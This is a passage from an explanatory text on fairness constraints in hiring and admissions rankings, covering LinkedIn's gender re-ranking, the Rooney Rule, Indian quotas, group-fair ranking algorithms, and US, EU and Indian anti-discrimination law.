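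## What happens when constraints are put into practice?

Constraints change who appears on a list, but there is much less evidence on whether they change who gets hired or how well those people do. LinkedIn's gender rule made its search results far more representative without a measurable effect on recruiters' activity. Studies of the National Football League's Rooney Rule disagree on whether it led teams to hire more minority head coaches. Quotas at Indian engineering colleges brought in more women and more students from disadvantaged castes, apparently without harming them academically.

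### LinkedIn's candidate search

When a recruiter searches LinkedIn for candidates, a model ranks the matching members by the likelihood of a successful hire. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, three LinkedIn engineers describe a final step that the company tested in 2018 to control the list's gender balance.

The target is the gender split among everyone who matches the search. It applies to every prefix, with minimums rounded down and maximums rounded up. LinkedIn fills the places with the greedy procedure described earlier. This procedure can fail to meet a minimum when there are four or more groups, because several minimums may rise at the same place. The engineers also devised a slower procedure that always meets the minimums, but they didn't need it for gender.

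For three weeks, a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters saw the re-ranked results.

| Measure | Ranking by score | With the gender rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches that met the minimums in every prefix | 33% | 95% |
| Top-100 share of the worse-represented gender, relative to its target | About 77% | About 99% |
| Messages recruiters sent | Baseline | No significant change (within 1%) |
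| Messages candidates accepted | Baseline | No significant change (within 1%) |

LinkedIn then applied the rule to all its recruiters worldwide. The stable message counts suggest that it didn't make the lists less useful to them, but we can't tell from the counts whether the original scores were biased. Accepting a message shows interest in a job, not ability to do it. The published results also give only totals, not figures by gender, so they would have looked the same if recruiters had skipped the women who moved up and written to the same men further down.

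The rule also takes the pool of matches as given. If women list fewer skills on their profiles than equally able men, fewer of them will match a search, which will lower the target.

In 2022 LinkedIn added "Diversity Nudges", which alert recruiters when the gender split of a talent pool is unbalanced (Thier, *Corporate America is still too male*, 2022). *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) sets out the company's broader policy. By default, LinkedIn's models should give scores that mean the same thing for every group, which is essentially Cleary's test. If they don't, engineers look for the cause and try fixes such as better training data, using group membership only as a last resort.

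The policy treats re-ranking and nudges separately, as ways to make the product more equitable. For example, a search might return 80 men and 20 women, all scored accurately. Re-ranking could put four women on each page of 20, and a nudge could suggest broader search criteria. On this view, a company may have reason to re-rank even when the scores are accurate.

The first independent audit, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025), found women still under-represented near the top. The researchers collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025, and inferred gender mostly from first names. In nearly all the searches written for specific jobs, women had less than their share of the first 25 places. The gap had mostly closed by the 100th place, but was still significantly larger than LinkedIn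 had reported. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women were also more likely than men to have dropped out of the top 25 or top 50, by about 7 percentage points.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still re-ranks by gender, because the gap shrinks further down the list. This is weak evidence, since the gap shrinks in any ranking. Once a list includes everyone who matched the search, each gender has exactly its share, and six of the eight searches with the most complete data returned fewer than 200 people. Rounding could also explain part of the shortfall at the top. If women are 10% of the matches, LinkedIn's published rule requires only two women in the first 25 places, which is 20% below their share.

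### The Rooney Rule in the NFL

In 2020 the NFL raised the Rooney Rule's requirement for head coaching jobs from one minority interviewee to two. According to VAVEL's *How NFL Teams Earn Extra Third Round Draft Picks Under Rooney Rule* (2026), the rule now includes in-person interviews for head coach and general manager jobs, and also covers coordinators, the senior assistants who run a team's offence or defence. Teams can also earn extra draft picks when another team hires one of their minority coaches or executives for a top job, which rewards them for developing candidates rather than for hiring them.

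In 2002, the last season before the rule, two of the 32 NFL teams had a Black head coach. Herring (2026) reports in *Here Are All The Black NFL Head Coaches In 2026* that the number reached seven in 2006 but had fallen to three by 2026. Knox (2026) reports in *8 NFL Coordinators Who Could Get Head Coaching Jobs* that ten teams had new head coaches that year, so there were plenty of vacancies.

These counts don't measure the rule's effect, because nobody knows how many Black coaches teams would have hired without it. DuBois (2016), in *The Impact of "Soft" Affirmative Action Policies on Minority Hiring in Executive Leadership*, used coaching jobs not covered by the rule as a comparison and estimated that minority candidates were about a fifth more likely to fill a head coaching vacancy after the rule than before it. Solow, Solow and Walker (2011), in *Moving On Up*, studied promotions among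 senior assistants and found no evidence that the rule had increased the number of minority head coaches.

With so few vacancies, even a large effect is hard to detect. Suppose the rule doubled the chance that a minority candidate fills a vacancy, from 10% to 20%. Ten vacancies would still produce no minority hires 11% of the time, compared with 35% without the rule.

A team can also comply without seriously considering the people it interviews. More than 20 coaches discussed problems with the rule in *‘I don’t want to be the Rooney’* (Rhim, Kahler and Reid, 2026), an ESPN report on complaints that it is rigged against them. Brian Flores, a coach who is suing the league, alleges that the New York Giants interviewed him in 2022 after deciding to hire someone else.

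### Quotas in Indian engineering colleges

The Indian Institutes of Technology created extra seats for women so that men would not lose places. Women's share of all seats rose from about 10% in 2011 to about 20% by 2020, the target for that year. Adding seats for women was almost certain to raise their share, so the increase is little evidence of how well they did after admission.

The best evidence on later performance comes from other Indian colleges. *Does Affirmative Action Work?* (Bagde, Epple and Taylor, 2016) studied quotas for women and disadvantaged castes at more than 200 engineering colleges. The quotas increased college attendance among these groups, particularly at the better colleges. The study found no evidence that quotas harmed students by placing them on courses they weren't prepared for, a common concern among critics.

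This supports quotas as a way of widening access, but it doesn't show whether they correct biased scores. If they did, the students admitted under a quota would do better than the applicants they displaced would have done. The admitted students could all benefit from a better college and still do slightly worse.

### When the best women miss out

As an earlier example showed, constraints on both race and sex can leave out the best members of some groups while including the best of others.

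*Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, by Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, gives an example of choosing a four-person committee from twelve candidates. The committee must include two men, two women and at least one person of each race.

| | White | Black | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

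The highest-scoring valid committee is A, B, G and K, with 373 points. It includes the two best men but leaves out the two best women. A committee of A, C, E and K has 372 points and includes the best man, the best woman, the best white candidate and one of the two best Black candidates.

Yang and colleagues measure such losses by dividing the lowest score selected from a group by the highest score rejected from it and capping the ratio at 1.

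| Group | A, B, G, K | A, C, E, K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Women | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| White | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Black | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Asian | 0.99 | 0.99 |

This measure barely changes when C gains a place, because the only rejected person it considers is the highest-scoring one, who is now D. A second measure counts everyone passed over. For each person selected, it takes all the members of their group who scored at least as high and calculates the share of their combined score that belongs to those selected. The group's result is the lowest of these shares. For women, it rises from 0.32 to 0.40 under the second committee.

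The proposed remedy requires each group to reach a minimum value on one of these measures. A computer search makes the lowest value as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, before maximising the total score. The problem is NP-hard, but Yang and colleagues report that standard software solves reasonably large cases quickly.

If the women's scores are more than about 14% too low and the men's are exact, the committee of A, C, E and K has the higher true utility.

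### People who fall far down the list

A constraint can move a few people down many places while leaving average quality almost unchanged. FA*IR, for example, moved one person down 319 places on the COMPAS data. *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2020) measures the worst case by dividing each person's new rank by their original rank and taking the largest result.

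Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 50 men hold the first 50 places in a ranking and 50 women hold the next 50. If each block of ten places must be half women, each block will also hold five men. The five men in the last block must include at least one from the original top 46, and his rank almost doubles because he now finishes 91st or lower. More generally, if a group can take at most a share s of each block, someone's rank in a long list may have to grow by a factor of about 1/s.

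The remedy is an algorithm that limits how far anyone can fall in the ranking. With a 50% rule, it could start by spreading out the original list. The first two people stay where they are, the next two move to fifth and sixth place, the two after them to ninth and tenth, and so on. It then fills the gaps with people from further down, taking them from whichever group has too few members. Nobody's new rank is more than twice their original rank, and at least half of the original top 20 stay in the top 20.

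Gorantla and colleagues report that, in experiments on the COMPAS and German credit data, their algorithm combined group representation with small individual losses better than earlier methods. Their guarantee covers blocks anywhere in the list, not just those that start at the top. This is useful if a recruiter has already contacted the first few people, because the rest of the list remains balanced.

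The measure is less useful when there is a strict cutoff. In the ten-candidate example, the floor moves A3 only from fourth to fifth, but A3 loses the job as a result. Using the measure also means assuming that people deserve their original ranks. If the original ranking was biased, some of the people who fall are only losing ranks that the bias gave them.

### Wrong or missing group labels

A floor depends on records of group membership, which are often missing. Behzad and colleagues report that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. Guessing race or ethnicity from names is unreliable. In the audit, software that sorted candidates into four racial groups agreed with human annotators only 65.5% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 82% of the time. For gender, automated and human labels agreed 95% of the time.

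A small share of wrong group labels can badly weaken a floor. In the earlier example, 1,000 candidates, half from each group, compete for 100 places, with a bias factor of 0.7 and a floor of 50 for B. If 10% of each group has the wrong label, the selector still fills 50 places with people labelled B, but about 18 of them are really from A, because strong A candidates labelled B outscore most of B. Only about 32 of the 100 places go to B. The true total is 93.0, compared with 95.0 with correct labels and 90.0 without a floor.

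Mehrotra and Vishnoi propose using the probability that each person belongs to a group instead of a single label. In this example, the probabilities would also have to depend on the score, because anyone who scores above 0.7 must be from A, whatever their label. If the selector ignored scores and counted everyone labelled B as 90% likely to be from B, and everyone labelled A as 10% likely, the original selection would appear to meet the floor exactly. To calculate the right probabilities, the selector needs to know something about the bias, which a floor was supposed to make unnecessary.

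### When a later stage is biased

A floor on a shortlist doesn't control who gets hired. Suppose the ten candidates compete for four places on a shortlist and then for two jobs, and a bias factor of 0.4 applies to B's scores. Without a floor, the whole shortlist comes from A. With a floor of two, it consists of A1, A2, B1 and B2. If the interviews reveal everyone's true utility, the employer hires A1 and B1, for a total utility of 19 instead of 18. But if the interviewers also underrate B by more than about 11%, they hire A1 and A2, just as they would without the floor.

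One remedy is to set a minimum for group representation in the final selection as well, although this is harder to defend legally than a rule about interviews. Another is to reduce bias in the interviews. Either way, an employer needs to compare selection rates at each stage, because unbalanced hiring from a balanced shortlist suggests a different problem from an unbalanced shortlist. Such hiring doesn't prove bias, since the shortlisted candidates may really differ.

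### Do evaluators learn from the people they select?

A panel that has to consider people it underrates may discover its mistake. Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term*, model this as a series of selections. In each round, the panel draws its bias factor from a probability distribution with an average of a/(a + b). After each round, it sees the true utility of everyone it shortlisted. When people from the disfavoured group do better than the panel estimated, a rises. If a rose from 2 to 6 while b stayed at 2, the average bias factor would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

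In the model, bias falls at a rate of roughly 1 divided by the length of the shortlist when one place is reserved, and roughly 1 divided by the number of candidates when none is. For a shortlist of four from 400 applicants, that is about 1/4 compared with 1/400. The difference is large because, without a reserved place, a heavily biased panel rarely shortlists anyone from the group and so rarely sees evidence that would correct its bias.

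The assumptions guarantee some improvement. Both groups are equally good, the panel sees true utility without error, and no experience can increase the panel's bias, b.

Celis, Hays and colleagues also ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants repeatedly chose coloured tiles, with the displayed values of one colour set too low, and saw the true values after each round. Participants who had to include tiles of that colour came to choose significantly more of them than the rule required, compared with participants without the rule. The total value of their choices was not much lower.

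The experiment with coloured tiles shows that people can learn to correct for a consistent error when they get quick and accurate feedback. But people don't bring prejudices to coloured tiles as they may to social groups. Employers may also wait years to find out how well someone performs, and a biased supervisor may write the assessment. One bad hire could strengthen a stereotype, as happened in the experiment with invented ethnic groups. A rule that makes employers keep hiring from the group would at least give them more chances to find out that the first result was bad luck.

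Behzad and colleagues describe simulations by Akpinar and colleagues of systems that recommend new connections on a social network. In the simulations, common rules for giving groups equal exposure looked fair overall but increased inequality over time, because people with large networks kept gaining more connections.

### Do candidates try less hard?

Candidates may also adjust their effort to what they expect to gain from being selected. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which the scores are exact but one group expects to gain less from selection. For example, women might expect lower pay after qualifying. The paper cites a US pay gap in which women earned 83.1% of what men earned in 2021. The model predicts how such expectations would affect effort, but the researchers did not measure this in real candidates.

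In the simplest version, a candidate's score is the effort they put in. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, a place is worth between 0 and 1 to people in A, and everyone in B values it 20% less. In a large pool, candidates try to reach the cutoff only if a place is worth at least that much effort to them.

| Share of pool selected | Cutoff | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Impact ratio |
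| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.44 | 56% | 44% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 29% | 11% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 20% | 0% | 0 |

Lower expectations produce the same kind of gap as a biased score does, and this gap also grows as places become scarcer. An employer who compared later performance at equal scores would find no bias, because the people in B who didn't try really do have lower scores.

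In this model, floors have a mixed effect on effort, although a common objection to them is that guaranteed places make people work less. If the selector took 20% of each group, the cutoff for B would fall from 0.71 to 0.64, so more people in B would compete but each would need less effort to win. The cutoff for A would rise to 0.80, and successful candidates in A would work harder. The average score of those selected would rise from 0.71 to 0.72.

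Celis, Huang and colleagues consider two other remedies: offering more places or raising what the disadvantaged group expects to gain. They work out which would be cheaper for an institution that wants to meet a target such as the four-fifths rule.

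## What does the law allow, and can the scores be corrected instead?

A floor that puts B2 ahead of A3 uses group membership to decide who gets a job. If the groups are races or sexes, US employers usually can't do that, even with good reason to think their scores are too low for one group. Dividing that group's scores by the bias factor would break a more specific ban. This is one reason some computer scientists look for a single scoring formula that produces a balanced selection, though it is unsettled whether US law allows that either.

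### The conflict in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from treating people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (disparate treatment). In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court decided that Title VII also forbids some neutral rules that exclude one group more than another (disparate impact). Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance.

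Since Congress amended the statute in 1991, a disparate-impact case has had three steps. The applicants must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the defence succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

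An employer with a low impact ratio therefore has a reason to change whom it selects, but choosing people by race or sex to raise the ratio would be disparate treatment.

The 1991 amendments also ruled out the most direct correction. In the 1980s, government employment offices had converted scores on a general aptitude test into percentiles within racial groups before referring people to employers. Congress made it illegal to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race or sex. The law has no exception for a test that underrates a group, so an employer who divided B's scores by 0.7 would break it even if 0.7 were exactly right. A floor of two in the ten-candidate example amounts to a cutoff of 8 for A and 4.9 for B, which would probably also be illegal. Whether an interviewer's rating or a model's score for a résumé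 counts as a test is less clear.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how the two rules can conflict for an employer. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that an employer may discard results for this reason only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and a low ratio is not enough. The city would also have needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

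In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It objected, among other things, that the programmes had no measurable goals and no logical end point. A proportional floor for Black applicants at a US university is now almost impossible to defend, though applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives. The case did not concern employers or sex.

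### Federal policy since April 2025

In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That September, the EEOC announced that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact, according to a letter to its chair from Representative Bobby Scott.

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) went much further. In this opinion, dated 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, concludes that the EEOC's guidelines on selection are unconstitutional because they push employers into race-based decisions. The office presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job-related, and would hold employers liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. It treats disparate impact only as a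 way of detecting probable intentional discrimination.

Three weeks later, the EEOC withdrew separate 1979 guidelines that had encouraged voluntary affirmative action. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith. The Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact rule in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. OPM, the agency that oversees federal staffing, has removed references to the selection guidelines from its hiring rules.

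Those guidelines, the source of the four-fifths threshold, were still formally in place in the autumn. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. By early December, there was no sign of a final rule.

None of this repeals the statute. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves, and the opinion doesn't have the legal weight of a court ruling, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former leaders of the agencies that enforce equal employment law have criticised the opinion for relying on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and for ignoring how the *Ricci* majority reconciled the two rules. That is a fair criticism of its low standard for employers.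 But the Office of Legal Counsel also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that narrowed voting rights law in a similar way, so the courts could yet adopt its view.

For now, US employers face less federal pressure to raise a low impact ratio and more risk if they use a floor to do it.

### Positive action in the EU and reserved places in India

EU law also bans discrimination by sex, but the treaties let member states give "specific advantages" to the underrepresented sex in working life. The EU's Court of Justice has set the limits case by case. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men. It accepted a similar rule in *Marschall* (1997) because the employer could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified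 candidate of the underrepresented sex to a better qualified candidate of the other sex.

If B were women, an employer could therefore use sex to choose between two people with about the same score, but not to put B2 (4.9) ahead of A3 (6). A floor on an interview list is easier to defend. In *Badeck* (2000), the court accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were underrepresented. A 2022 directive gave large listed companies until June 2026 to fill 40% of non-executive board seats, or 33% of all board seats, with the underrepresented sex. Companies below the target must generally prefer that sex when candidates are equally qualified.

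India requires central universities and colleges to reserve 15% of places for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, 27% for Other Backward Classes and 10% for poorer applicants outside those categories. An applicant from a reserved category who scores high enough for an open place normally takes that place, leaving the reserved one for someone else.

This makes a reserved place stronger than a floor of the same size. If one of the four places in the ten-candidate example is reserved for B, the three open places go to A1, A2 and B1, and the reserved place goes to B2. This is the best selection, whereas a floor of one would leave the original selection unchanged.

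### One formula for everyone

Most of the algorithms described earlier apply a constraint after the scores are known. Cai (2025), in *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection*, warns that this may amount to judging different groups by different criteria, and cites *Ricci* to show the legal risk. Cai instead looks for one set of weights that gives a balanced selection when applied to every applicant.

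In the earlier example, the college admitted too few women when it weighted grades and SAT scores equally. Women had lower average SAT scores than men, so moving weight from the SAT to grades can help. To keep the two roughly equal, the college might let the weight on grades vary between 0.45 and 0.55 and choose the weight closest to 0.5 that meets its target for admitting women. If no weight in that range meets the target, the college has to give up either the target or roughly equal weights.

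Cai uses five hypothetical applicants to illustrate ties, and they can also show how the search works. Suppose the college has two places and wants to admit at least one woman, and Y is the only woman among the five.

| Applicant | Grades | Test | Score with 50% on grades | Score with 58% | Score with 65% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| W | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.550 | 0.526 | 0.505 |
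| X | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.542 | 0.535 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.553 | 0.578 |
| Z | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.548 | 0.590 |

V always gets in. As the weight on grades rises, each applicant's score changes along a straight line, and two applicants can swap places only where their lines cross. Y overtakes X at a weight of 0.556 and falls behind Z at 0.6, so any weight between those two gives Y the second place. None of these weights is in the college's preferred range.

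A computer can follow the line of whoever holds the last place and update the number of women at each crossing. With 10,000 applicants, about 50 million pairs of lines might cross, but most crossings happen far from the cutoff. When there are many places, Cai turns the search into an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each applicant, which standard software can solve. On real data, the two methods were up to several orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier method.

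At 0.556, the weight closest to the original, X and Y are tied, and rounding to 0.55 gives the place back to X. Cai therefore also measures the change by how much total score the selection loses under the original weights. V and Y total 1.425 under equal weights, compared with 1.45 for V and either W or X, so the loss is 1.7%. This loss is the same for every weight between 0.556 and 0.6, so the college can choose one from the middle, such as 0.58, where small changes to the weight don't affect who is selected.

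Ties also cause a legal problem. Cai counts weights as fair if at least one way of breaking the ties meets the floors. At 0.556, the college would have to choose Y over X because Y is a woman, which is the kind of decision a single formula was supposed to avoid.

### Why the search is hard

With three or more attributes, such as grades, a test and an essay, the lines become planes and the search gets much harder. Cai proves that the search is at least as hard as deciding whether any three of n points lie on a straight line, and no known method does this in substantially fewer than n² steps.

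The proof uses a pool with one applicant from the protected group and, for each point, a mirror-image pair of other applicants. Whatever the weights, at least one member of each pair scores no higher than the protected applicant. Both members score no higher only if they both tie with that applicant, which happens when the point lies on a line determined by the weights. Cai sets the number of places so that the protected applicant can get in only if three pairs tie with them at once. Finding weights that admit the protected applicant therefore means finding three points on a line.

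In the worst case, each additional attribute probably multiplies the work by about the number of applicants. Many protected groups make even short lists hard to compute. If the number of groups grows slowly with the pool, probably no method is much faster than trying every possible selection, and there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five people from 1,000. With only a few groups, short lists remain manageable.

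### What new weights can't correct

New weights can help only if the groups differ more on some attributes than on others. If B's grades and test scores are both 30% too low, B's total is 30% too low under any weights, and the bias factor stays at 0.7. The college may still find weights that admit more of B, but only by favouring people with an unusual mix of grades and test scores.

If only the test is biased, moving weight to grades reduces the bias slowly. For an applicant in B whose true grades and test score are equal, the overall bias factor is 0.85 with equal weights and 0.88 with 60% on grades. The factor reaches 1 only if the college ignores the test, and then the college loses any information the test provides about applicants within each group.

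The weights also depend on the pool. In the example with five applicants, an additional man who scored 0.75 for grades and 0.5 on the test would outscore Y at every weight. A similar problem may explain why pymetrics's constraint against adverse impact didn't prevent gaps among real applicants.

### Does a neutral formula avoid the legal problem?

It probably does so only in part. In *Ricci*, witnesses had suggested changing the exam weights from 60% written and 40% oral to 30% written and 70% oral, which would have put three Black candidates in contention for promotion. The majority found no evidence that the new weights were equally valid, and added that adopting them could well have violated the ban on altering test scores by race. It also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

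It therefore matters when and why the employer chooses the weights. New weights are easiest to defend if a study done before anyone applies shows that they predict performance at least as well as the old ones. The third step of a disparate-impact case even encourages employers to look for such alternatives. It is much harder to defend a program that takes this year's applicants, their race and a target of 10% as inputs and searches for weights that meet the target, because its settings are a written record of why the employer chose those weights.

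The Office of Legal Counsel takes the strictest view, treating even a race-neutral step as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance.

The Supreme Court may soon settle part of this. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The schools admit pupils by lottery from those who score high enough on standardised tests. Pupils at richer schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores to enter the lottery. A group of parents says that the policy, though neutral on its face, is meant to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils still made up at least as large a share of those admitted as of applicants.

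The dispute is partly about whether to compare a group's result with its share of the pool or with its result under the old scores. If new weights gave the two groups in the ten-candidate example two places each, A's share of the places would match its share of the pool, and by the lower courts' reasoning it would have suffered no disproportionate harm. But A would have lost one of the three places it got under the old scores. If the Supreme Court accepts that kind of loss as evidence of discrimination, almost any formula chosen to help one group becomes open to challenge. The case concerns public schools, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that it could affect employment law too.

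### Other ways to correct the scores

Hiding group membership is the easiest correction to defend legally, and the Office of Legal Counsel lists blind auditions among the practices it presumes to be job-related. But it can backfire if assessors make allowances when they know someone's group. In a French experiment that Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon published in 2015, employers who received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview minority applicants. The employers had volunteered, so they may have been unusually sympathetic to those applicants.

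Deleting the group column from a model's data leaves proxies in place. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a way to check for them. The auditor calculates how much each feature raised or lowered each applicant's score, then trains a second model to predict the applicant's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the scoring model is treating the groups differently, even if both have the same selection rate. For example, one feature might raise women's scores while another lowers them, so that the effects cancel out. But the second model would also succeed if the groups differed in a relevant skill, so the check can't show that the scores are wrong.

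When several people assess the same candidates, their disagreements contain information about bias. Ferrara's thesis includes a method for rankings built from pairwise comparisons, in which assessors say which of two candidates is better. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such choices into scores, with a bias parameter for each assessor. In a simple version, the chance that an assessor prefers candidate i from group B to candidate j from group A is

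1 / (1 + e^−(qᵢ + b − qⱼ))

where qᵢ and qⱼ are the candidates' qualities and b is the assessor's bias, negative if it is against B. Suppose one assessor prefers i half the time and another does so 27% of the time. The second assessor's b must then be lower by 1.

But we can't tell from these choices which assessor is fair. If we raise the quality of everyone in B by 1 and lower every assessor's b by 1, the formula gives the same chances as before. Comparisons can therefore show that some assessors are harsher on B than others, but not that all of them share a bias. To detect a shared bias, the selector needs something beyond the comparisons, such as an assessor known to be fair or an assumption that the groups are equally good.

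Ranking people by percentile within their own group doesn't require an estimate of the bias. In the ten-candidate example, A1 and B1 are in the top fifth of their groups and A2 and B2 are in the next fifth, so these four get the places. This method works for any bias that preserves the order within each group, but only if the groups are equally good. It usually selects the same people as a proportional floor for each group. US law doesn't let employers rank test scores this way by race or sex.

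Training a model to predict a better target can remove the bias at its source, as when Obermeyer and colleagues predicted illness instead of cost. The selector doesn't have to know anyone's group to apply the new scores, or assume that the groups are equal. But data on the right outcome can be hard to get. A firm that switches from predicting how long people stay to predicting their supervisors' ratings may replace one bias with another.

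| Correction | What the selector needs to know | Does group membership affect an individual's score? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide group membership | That assessors are biased when they see it | No |
| Divide by the bias factor | The size of the bias | Yes |
| Remove assessors' bias from comparisons | Who judged whom, and one fair reference point | Yes |
| Percentiles within groups | That the groups are equally good | Yes |
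| New weights | Which attributes are biased | Only through the choice of weights |
| Better target | Which outcome matters, with unbiased data on it | No |

### Choosing between a constraint and a correction

A proportional floor needs an assumption about how good the groups are, while rescaling the scores needs an estimate of the bias. Take the earlier example of 1,000 candidates and 100 places, with B's scores 30% too low. These are the true totals if the groups are equally good and if B's true utilities are 10% lower:

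| Method | Equal groups | B truly 10% lower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank by score | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Divide B's scores by 0.8 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
| Divide B's scores by 0.7 | 95.0 | 91.3 |
| Divide B's scores by 0.5 | 90.0 | 81.0 |
| Floor of 50 for B | 95.0 | 90.3 |

Dividing by the right factor gives the best selection in both columns, so the selector doesn't need to know which column is true. But a selector who wrongly thinks the factor is 0.5 gives every place to B. That is as bad as doing nothing if the groups are equal, and far worse if B is truly weaker. The floor of 50 avoids this error because it never gives B more than 50 places while A's scores are higher.

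A floor also works when the selector can't inspect the source of the scores, such as a vendor's model, as long as the order within each group is sound. A better target or a less biased assessment can also correct the order within groups, and it can keep working when the applicants change. A floor of 50, by contrast, would be too high the next year if only 30 of the best 100 applicants came from B.
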